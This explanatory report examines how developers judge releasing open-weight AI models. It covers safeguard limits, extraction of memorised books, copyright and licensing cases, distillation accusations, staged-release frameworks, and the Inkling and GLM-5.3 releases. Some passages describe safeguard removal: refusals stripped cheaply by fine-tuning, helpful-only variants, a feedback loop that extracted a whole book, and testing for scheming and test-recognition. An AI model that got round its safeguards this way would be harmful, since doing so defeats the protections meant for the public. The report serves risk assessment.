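Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, in five groups:

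- Training data: which harms filtering can prevent, how to filter many languages and kinds of data accurately, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.
- Resistance to tampering: how to make unlearning last, how to change a model's beliefs without side effects, and how to stop it using hazardous information that it looks up.
- Testing: how to build common benchmarks, which modifications represent the worst case, which attacks are redundant, and how to check thousands of derivatives.
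- Staged release: whether a developer can keep part of a model on its own servers without attackers reconstructing that part, how to make this fast enough to compete, and whether special hardware or encryption could restrict use.
- Tracing: three problems in identifying models and their derivatives after release.

Some proposed safeguards are far from practical use. Existing methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle tens of millions of weights, while the largest open-weight models have trillions. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a model, at least in the small models researchers have tried. An assessor should give no credit to a plan that depends on solving one of these problems after release.

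### A rule of thumb for each safeguard

| Safeguard | What it stops | Whom it stops | Evidence that would justify more credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Direct harmful requests to the unaltered model | Casual users who don't look for an altered copy | Outside teams with the weights fail to remove the refusals cheaply, and no working altered copies appear after a limited release |
| Separate filter | Harmful prompts and answers wherever the filter is running | Customers of hosts that keep it on, and honest companies' users | Commitments from the main hosts, with low running costs and few false alarms |
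| Knowledge removal after training | Questions on the removed subject, until someone fine-tunes the model | People who only send prompts | The knowledge stays away after both harmless and hostile fine-tuning by outsiders |
| Training to resist tampering | The attacks it was trained against, and perhaps similar ones | People who copy a standard attack and give up when it fails | Independent teams try many attacks and settings, report the best result for the attacker, and find ordinary skills intact |
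| Filtered training data | Recall of specialist facts, mainly in biology | People who lack the data or skill to reteach the subject and can't supply the facts in the prompt | Comparison with an unfiltered twin at a similar size to the released model, including hostile fine-tuning and search tools |

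## Copyright, licences and other intellectual property risks

A model's weights can contain long passages from other people's books, and a developer that publishes the weights may be distributing those passages to everyone who downloads them. The developer may also have trained the model on answers from a competitor's model, or may give away rights it meant to keep. An assessor should examine these risks separately, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. For example, a developer that paid for every book in its training data may still have broken a competitor's terms of service, and a licence on the finished model cannot grant rights the developer never had.

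### How a model comes to contain a book

A model mostly learns general patterns during training, but its weights also store some passages word for word, especially those that appear many times in the training data. Researchers call this memorisation. They test for it by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest, which they call extraction.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may recite a passage on one attempt and not on the next. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the probability that a model will continue a passage exactly. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 90, 80 and 95 per cent, the model will produce all three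 about 68 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95).

The probability that a model will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly is 61 per cent if each token has a 99 per cent chance, 0.5 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance, and about one in a quadrillion if each has a 50 per cent chance. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so even a 1 per cent probability of reproducing the passage almost always means that the model has memorised it.

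Cooper and colleagues took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To check that chance couldn't produce such results, they also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

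### Most books barely, a few almost whole

The study covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library. The table shows, for three of the models, how much of two books each could reproduce. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was among those who sued Meta over the training of Llama.

| Model | Book | Share continued exactly at least 1% of the time | At least 10% of the time | At least half the time |
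|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

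The amount a model memorises varies between books, and an average over many books would hide this. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models of similar size also differ. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for an early DeepSeek model. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size, so a developer can't reuse memorisation results from the previous version.

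Extracting short passages is an impractical way to pirate a book, because a reader would need half the text to prompt for the other half. But Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program of about 100 lines fed the model's output back to it and supplied a chapter heading whenever the model stopped. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

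The figures probably understate memorisation, since they count only exact matches after short prompts. Lengthening the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. But Cooper and colleagues chose half of the books by hand, partly for their popularity, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common memorisation is across all books. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer would need to run new tests on a model like GLM-5.3.

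### Why publication raises the legal stakes

A provider can block answers that match protected texts, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. Publication may also weaken the developer's fair use defence in the United States, where the law allows some copying without permission. US law treats copies a company uses only internally differently from copies it gives to others. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model on its developer's own servers can resemble an internal copy, while published weights are themselves the product. Publishing the weights doesn't rule out a fair use defence, but it makes earlier cases on internal copying less helpful to the developer.

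If a court found that a model was an unlawful copy of a book, it could treat each download as another act of distribution. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, regardless of the number of downloads, so the maximum for 200 books would be $30 million. A court could also order the developer to destroy the model, though this would have little effect on copies that other people already hold.

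Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. They suggest that lawmakers might want to protect developers from crushing damages, but perhaps not developers who knew their training choices would greatly increase memorisation. Removing duplicate texts from the training data is one way to reduce memorisation.

### Courts disagree about whether weights are a copy

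On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against two OpenAI companies. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors, which GEMA said ChatGPT repeated at length in response to simple questions. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

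If other courts follow this reasoning, a German company that runs an open-weight model containing the same lyrics could be storing an unlawful copy. Responsibility for the model's answers is less clear. The Decoder reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, not the users, because OpenAI chose the data, trained the model and ran it. The developer of an open-weight model also chooses the data and trains the model, but another company may run it.

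The ruling would also be harder for an open-weight developer to obey. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licences from rights holders and retraining as possible ways to comply. A developer can obtain a licence or retrain its next version, but it can't add a filter to copies that other people run.

A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by distributing the image generator Stable Diffusion in the UK. The claim depended on whether creating the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy". The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judge found it was not, because the weights were the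 product of patterns learned in training and did not store the photographs.

The rulings conflict on the law, but they also concern different facts. The Munich court found that the lyrics were in the models because simple questions could get the models to output them, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's works. The results for Llama suggest that both kinds of finding can be correct, since one model can contain nearly all of *1984* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. A developer should therefore be wary of relying on the London ruling for a work that its own model reproduces.

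Neither ruling settled the question. The London judge allowed Getty to appeal on a point where "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", according to The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as still pending before Munich's higher regional court in September 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify the relevant law in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

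The main US rulings have dealt with training, not the distribution of weights. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Meta defeated a claim by Kadrey and other authors that training Llama on their books was unlawful, but the judge indicated that authors with better evidence of market harm might win. Cooper and colleagues report that neither court was receptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues could give future claimants better evidence, but only about particular books and models.

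### Copyright duties in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that right, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. The policy must cover how developers find and respect these reservations. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

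The Act exempts some free and open-source models from other documentation duties, but not from these two. A developer that publishes weights under a licence with commercial restrictions may not qualify for the exemption. The copyright duties are separate from the Act's safety duties for the most capable models.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models has a chapter on copyright. Developers that sign it commit to:

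- keeping a copyright policy and assigning responsibility for it;
- not bypassing paywalls or other technical barriers when they collect web data, and excluding sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
- following machine-readable reservations, including the robots.txt files in which websites give instructions to crawlers;
- reducing the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and prohibiting infringing uses in its terms, or in its documentation if the model is open source;
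- giving rights holders a contact and a way to complain.

Following these rules does not remove the risk from memorisation. The Munich court held that the text and data mining exception does not cover works that remain in a model, so a developer could collect a song lawfully and still infringe copyright by publishing weights that contain it.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer might send a million programming problems to a closed model, keep the answers that work and fine-tune its own model on them. Distillation is routine, but companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

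In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of open-weight models of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, account information and help from other companies. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distil OpenAI's models.

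Both accusers compete with these developers, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The logs also can't show which answers a developer used or how much those answers improved its model. Critics replied that Anthropic had trained on books without their authors' permission. That weakens Anthropic's moral position but has no bearing on whether its account of the logs is accurate.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gains from distillation. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be few beside the more than 30 million practice attempts that Thinking Machines Lab reports for Inkling's reinforcement learning. But small sets of good examples can matter, as they did when Meta turned Llama 2 into a chat assistant. A model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence of distillation, because it could have learned the name from conversations that people posted online.

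The law is unsettled even where the facts are clear. Copyright in the US requires a human author, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers model outputs and weights unlikely to qualify. A company whose model was distilled might have a stronger claim for breach of contract, but it would have to show who controlled the accounts used for the distillation. Someone who only downloads the resulting model has not agreed to that contract. For now, a developer accused of distillation may face more risk from lost customers, blocked accounts and government restrictions than from a copyright claim.

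Thinking Machines says it began Inkling's fine-tuning with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, and that this took a small fraction of the computing power. An assessor can therefore check Kimi K2.5's licence, but should ask for the full list of models because the announcement doesn't name the others.

Thinking Machines Lab's account of its other training data is much less useful. Its *Training Data Documentation* says the data comes from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, and may include protected works, but names no datasets. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the document. A developer can therefore be open about distillation and still give outsiders little help in judging its copyright risk.

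Developers can also use distilled data without knowing it. *Output derivatives clause*, a post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, says that many datasets on Hugging Face don't name the model that generated them. It proposes a licence under which anyone who distils a model must keep the same terms and say where the new model came from. The terms would help only if a court enforced them for outputs that may not have copyright protection.

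### What the developer gives away

Under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone can change a model, sell it or offer it as a service in competition with its developer. Apache 2.0 also grants users a licence to certain patents. The developer can choose stricter terms for its next model, but they don't apply to the old one. For example, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under MIT, so its new conditions for GLM-5.3 don't affect GLM-5.2.

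Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while leading Chinese developers have added restrictions to their licences.

| Model | Licence | Main commercial condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Apache 2.0 | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Its own | Very large companies that host or fine-tune the model for others must pass a security review |
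| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |
| Kimi K3 | Its own | Companies that run or fine-tune the model for others need a commercial agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | Its own | Companies above a revenue threshold need an agreement |

GLM-5.3's licence requires a company to pass a review before any commercial use if it gives others access to the model, or to fine-tuning of it, and if it and its affiliates together earn more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.AI may "reasonably" determine the review's scope and method. According to noze, the clause exempts products that build the model into specific features, and services that only pass requests on to another host. For almost everyone else, the licence works like the MIT licence.

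Brand and Lambert point out that the English version of the licence doesn't define "affiliates", while Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese version. A subsidiary of a large group might therefore be unsure whether it needs a review.

The clause could improve security if Z.AI used it to make the largest cloud companies run filters and watch for abuse, but it could also be a commercial barrier to them. An attacker can avoid the clause by using a smaller host or by downloading GLM-5.3-Flash, which has no such condition. An assessor should count the clause only as a possible influence on a few large hosts, and only after seeing what the reviews require.

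### Whether a licence can prevent misuse

Some developers publish an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited purposes such as making weapons or spying on people. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85 per cent stated a licence, but only 21 per cent had such a policy in their documentation or licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it on the model pages.

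Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce many of these policies. US courts are often reluctant to hold people to terms that are only available through a link and that they were never asked to accept. A permissive licence can also undermine a separate policy. Apache 2.0 deliberately gives users broad rights without conditions, so a developer that publishes a model under it and then forbids certain uses in a policy on its website has made conflicting statements.

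A developer can avoid that conflict by putting the restrictions in the licence, as Meta did with earlier Llama models. But most open licences work by permitting something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who received a copy from another user may never have agreed to a contract. The developer also has to discover the misuse, which is difficult without usage logs.

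Even an enforceable licence mainly affects people who have something to lose in court. It gives a hosting company a reason to close an abusive customer's account and a legal department a reason to reject a project, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal group that already plans to steal money.

### How restrictions disappear

Derivatives of open-weight models often omit the original licence terms. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that 119,898 models, about 13 per cent of those it analysed, lacked restrictive terms that applied to the models they were derived from. For instance, some people had relabelled derivatives of Llama 3 as Apache 2.0. Half of the direct derivatives of models with a licence listed as "other" lost all their licence information. Hugging Face lists GLM-5.3's licence as "other", so derivatives may easily omit the model's review clause in the same way.

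*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives similar examples from a study of two million models. Google's earlier Gemma terms required anyone who passed on a derivative to include the agreement, which listed prohibited uses. The study also found MIT licences, which permit sale, on derivatives of models licensed for non-commercial use.

Relabelling a model with a new licence doesn't cancel the original terms. A company that trusts the new label may unknowingly break those terms, and the original developer may have to pursue both the person who removed them and the companies that used the relabelled model.

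Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62 per cent passed through at least one item with no declared licence. Books3 circulated under an MIT label, although the books' authors had granted no such rights. The problem is concentrated in a few popular datasets. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for about 90 per cent of the cases in which a downstream model received a definite licence. A developer could therefore remove much of the uncertainty by checking its most widely used sources first.

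Licences written for AI models, which often prohibit particular uses, were kept in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) had earlier put the figure at 0.4 per cent. Violations are probably less common than these figures suggest, because Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels without checking whether applications followed the terms. An application can have an MIT licence for its own code and still follow the terms of the model it uses.

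Permissive licences persisted from dataset to application in 95 per cent of chains, but this may be weak evidence of compliance. If developers label everything permissive by habit, their labels will match whenever the original licence was also permissive. Only about 7 per cent of the models on Hugging Face list their training data in a form that Jewitt and colleagues could trace, and compliance among the rest may be better or worse.

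### Checks before release

The developer should complete these checks while it can still retrain the model, replace data or choose another licence:

- Data records. For each dataset, the developer records where it came from, how and when the company obtained it, which licence applied and whether rights holders had opted out. A permissive label is not enough if the person who attached it had no rights to the material. The records should also show which pirated sources the developer looked for and removed.
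- Records of other models' outputs. The developer lists every model that generated or graded training data, with its version and terms of use. It asks data suppliers for the same information and searches purchased data for signs of unnamed models.
- Extraction tests. Evaluators test popular books, song lyrics, news articles and code, along with works whose owners have complained. They use long and short prompts, include works the model can't have seen as a control, and report each work separately. The tests need not be expensive. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the 394 chip-days that Cooper and colleagues used would cost about $28,000 for more than 3,000 experiments, though larger models would cost more.
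- Tests without filters. Evaluators repeat the extraction tests on the base model if the developer plans to publish it, and on a chat version after some ordinary fine-tuning. A refusal to recite a book may disappear with the other refusals.
- A decision on memorised works. Before testing, the developer decides how much recitation it will accept. If a work exceeds the limit, the developer can obtain a licence, retrain with fewer copies of the text, or keep the weights private.
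- Licence compatibility. Lawyers compare the proposed licence with the terms of every dataset, base model and software component. They put any use restrictions in the licence itself and define terms such as "affiliate". The developer includes the full licence text with the weights, since Jewitt and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 96 per cent of items with permissive labels lacked it.
- Countries. Lawyers consider where people will download and host the model as well as where the developer trained it. The London and Munich rulings could lead to different advice about the same weights.
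- A takedown contact. The developer publishes an address for rights holders and names someone with the authority to act on complaints. That person needs access to the data records and the extraction test, so that they can check whether the model contains the work.

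## Deciding whether, when and how to release

After testing a model, a developer still needs a rule for turning the results into a release decision. Besides publishing or withholding the weights, it can run a hosted service, give access to selected users or wait. So far, developers have mostly written their own rules and judged their own compliance.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues attach a release decision to each of three zones:

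- Green: the developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way to hear about problems afterwards. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that others could make from it, including ones without refusals.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further measures. The developer restricts access or widens it in steps, for instance by running a hosted service while it evaluates the release of the weights.
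- Red: the model has crossed a red line, meaning that it could lead to an outcome nobody should accept. The developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

On a hosted service, a developer can manage yellow-zone risk with identity checks, filters and monitoring, but it can't do so after it publishes the weights. This is the main reason Tse and colleagues set a lower limit for open weights.

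Suppose an assessor decides that attackers using a model should score no more than 45 on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. A hosted model that scores 60 can meet that limit if its outer safeguards lower attackers' scores by 15 points. An open-weight model gets no such reduction, and if fine-tuning and new tools could later add 10 points, it has to score 35 or less at release. These numbers are invented, but a developer has to estimate both the effect of the safeguards and the later gains to decide how much lower its limit should be for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

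Tse and colleagues don't suggest values for either. They give no test scores that separate the zones, and they take their red lines from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models, so a margin that suits a small model may be too narrow for a large one.

The amount of testing they recommend depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. But GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models at finding software flaws and trailed them at exploiting those flaws, and it is unclear which comparison should count. The thresholds are also relative, so if closed models become much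 more dangerous, an open-weight model that stays six months behind them still qualifies for the same checks, even though it has become more dangerous too.

It is also unclear how a model gets from yellow to green. Widening access slowly doesn't make the weights any safer, so something else has to justify the move, such as new test results, fixes to the software the model could attack, or another developer's release of an equivalent model.

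### Release rules at Meta and Thinking Machines

Meta's February 2025 framework linked release to a list of catastrophic scenarios in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of these scenarios, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. If a model would enable a scenario that was otherwise out of reach, Meta would stop developing the model. Meta could release less risky models.

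Meta has since issued an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in it that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. The second version's thresholds may differ from those of 2025, so anyone judging a new Meta model should use that version.

Thinking Machines has a looser rule, which is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A model too risky to publish can still go to vetted users or onto a monitored service, whereas Meta's 2025 rule would have kept it internal. A developer that can only publish a model or keep it internal has a strong commercial reason to decide that a borderline model is safe enough, and a middle option weakens that incentive.

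Unlike Meta, Thinking Machines has not named in advance the findings that would stop a release. It says it still has to work out what evidence should justify the next step, what should prompt a pause and how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, outsiders can't show that it broke its rule.

Even a definite rule is of limited use if nobody reports whether it was followed. Meta published its most advanced models in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against Meta's own framework, and no commitment in the framework to publish one.

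### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines describes what a developer can learn from each stage of a staged release but leaves the stopping conditions for later. The conditions in the last column below follow from what each stage can reveal.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the model | Which flaws it finds, and how quickly software makers can fix them | Serious flaws pile up faster than repairs |
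| The public uses a monitored service | What people try to misuse it for, and how often they succeed | Serious attempts that only filters and account bans are stopping |
| Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers | What people can teach it, and how training affects its refusals | Modest training produces a dangerous skill that earlier tests missed |
| Vetted researchers examine the weights | How easily the safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them | Outsiders get much more out of it than the developer did |
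| Anyone can download the weights | How people adapt it once no provider is in control | Nothing can, for this model, though the findings can affect the next one |

A monitored service may see little harm because its filters stop most misuse, but those filters won't be there once the provider publishes the weights. If 200 users ask for help with a biological weapon and the filters stop 198 of them, the provider should count all 200 requests when deciding whether to release the weights.

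In hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar stage, users train the model on their own data and goals through an interface, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors their use and can end their access. Thinking Machines judges that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access but less serious misuse than public weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits if others treat hosted fine-tuning as a normal step. Still, fine-tuning does help defenders. The team that won the US government's AI Cyber Challenge fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

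Each stage has to last long enough to produce evidence, but Thinking Machines also warns that if stages are too slow, defenders will be learning from a model that attackers no longer need. Waiting may likewise have little value for a developer with a rival close behind, because attackers could soon use the rival's model instead.

### Inkling, July 2026

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful skills easier to use.

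The company itself tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tested them on a broad set of harmful requests, including tasks in which a model acts through software tools. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models scored in line with other open-weight models on all these tests.

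Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model's behaviour.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.

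According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. The safeguard comparison sets a low bar, because open-weight models did poorly in SecureBio's refusal tests.

The company then trained helpful-only variants of both models and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to other open-weight models. Thinking Machines therefore concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

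The conclusion is plausible, since stronger open-weight models were already available. But the last study was less demanding than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines describes no training to make the variants better at biology or hacking. This difference matters more than usual for Inkling, because its developer promotes it as a model to customise.

Thinking Machines' account of the decision, dated 31 July, gives no scores and does not name the baseline models. An outsider would need both to check the finding, as well as the testers' own reports. They would also need to know how long and how deep the testers' access was, and how much training the helpful-only variants received.

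### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.AI made a harder decision a few weeks later, because GLM-5.3 was better at cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models. According to the model card, this ability developed faster than Z.AI expected as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

The release went as follows:

- On 14 August, Z.AI announced the model and gave access to selected partners. It said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety assessments and work on the safeguards, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.
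- Access then widened, and the model became available through an API.
- On 25 August, by noze's account, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, three days before the end of the two weeks.
- By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times.
- The assessments by CAISI and Anthropic followed later in September.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights. Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner on the framework, so Wagner isn't an independent source. Still, the precedent means that a rival that publishes its weights without delay now has to explain why.

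#### What two weeks could achieve

In two weeks, a developer can run automated cyber tests, remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test it again, let partners try the model on their own software, and fix faults in the filters and documentation.

Fourteen days is not enough time to repair much of the software at risk. To fix all 2,436 flaws that Z.AI reported, maintainers would have needed to repair about 174 a day, starting on the day of the announcement, and users would then have had to install the updates. Z.AI also could not have removed knowledge by filtering the original training data, because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was already public. A laboratory trial of biological uplift would have taken months.

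Much of the protection Z.AI added would not outlast the delay either. Reuters describes systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and people soon undid it. Z.AI also said only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, but it could enforce that only on its own service, not on a downloaded copy. According to Axios, the company acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model.

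The delay was therefore most useful for giving the partners a head start and a chance to discover a reason not to publish. Leaving the release date open would have helped with the second purpose. A company that announces the date before it has finished testing pressures its evaluators to finish on time and makes it more embarrassing to act on bad news.

#### What outsiders could check

The model card describes Z.AI's cyber benchmarks in unusual detail, including the software, settings and number of tasks, so another laboratory could repeat them. It gives no results from the safety evaluation, so a reader can't tell how an altered copy behaved, what the partners found or whether anyone tested the model on biology.

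To let others check its decision, Z.AI could have used 14 August to publish its test plan and its conditions for postponing the release, then published the test results with the weights. It could have withheld details that would help attackers and shown those details to an outside auditor. Flash needed its own test results because it is a different model and people downloaded it nearly five times as often. Giving an auditor the power to recommend a longer delay would also have helped, especially as Z.AI was under financial pressure. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes an analyst who considered the company's finances completely unsustainable.

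Both developers chose convenient comparisons. Thinking Machines compared itself with other open-weight models, and Z.AI compared itself with restricted closed models, which it said were leaving smaller defenders without help. Neither comparison is wrong, but a developer that chooses its own baseline, tests and deadline has a lot of influence over the assessment's conclusion.

### What the law requires

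As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the US requires a regulator's approval before a developer publishes weights.

The EU imposes the most demanding duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must evaluate the model with adversarial and other tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

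Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, and that it emphasizes safeguards before release and warning the companies that build on the model.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost a few thousand dollars, which would be far below that threshold. The person who makes the most dangerous derivative may therefore have none of a provider's duties.

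California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether open or closed. Their developers have to publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up can therefore release a very capable model with fewer obligations than a large company. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027. No US federal law requires safety tests before a developer publishes weights.

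China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mostly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, gives more specific advice. Tse and colleagues report that it urges model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer can follow all of this guidance and still publish a dangerous model.

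### The dispute over restricting open weights

The argument became heated in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

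#### The July letter

On 24 July, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibition. It had 77 signatories after three days, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included chip makers, cloud companies and hosts of open models, which profit when more people run those models, but also Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models.

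The signatories accept that the risks are real and that nobody can reverse a release, but they argue that closed models carry risks too. A closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if a few companies control all the capable models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and build defences, and customers can keep working if a provider changes its terms or prices.

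Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is good evidence for part of this. Its staff had to reverse-engineer the attack from the attackers' code and traces. CBS News reports that closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked this work. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2, where no provider could refuse its requests.

A company under attack can't wait days for a provider to grant an exception, so the model was useful because Hugging Face controlled it. But a provider could approve incident responders in advance and relax its filters for them. That would have solved Hugging Face's problem without public weights, though it wouldn't help a small firm that no provider had approved. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, and one defender's success can't show whether open weights help attackers more than defenders.

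The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing for misuse. People who use open-source software want its bugs fixed, but an attacker doesn't want a repaired model and can keep the old copy. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for harms that start small and grow, but a pandemic would already be a disaster by the time the harm was demonstrated.

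#### Anthropic's reply

Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones launching attacks. He wrote that a ban would protect his company from competition and do nothing about misuse.

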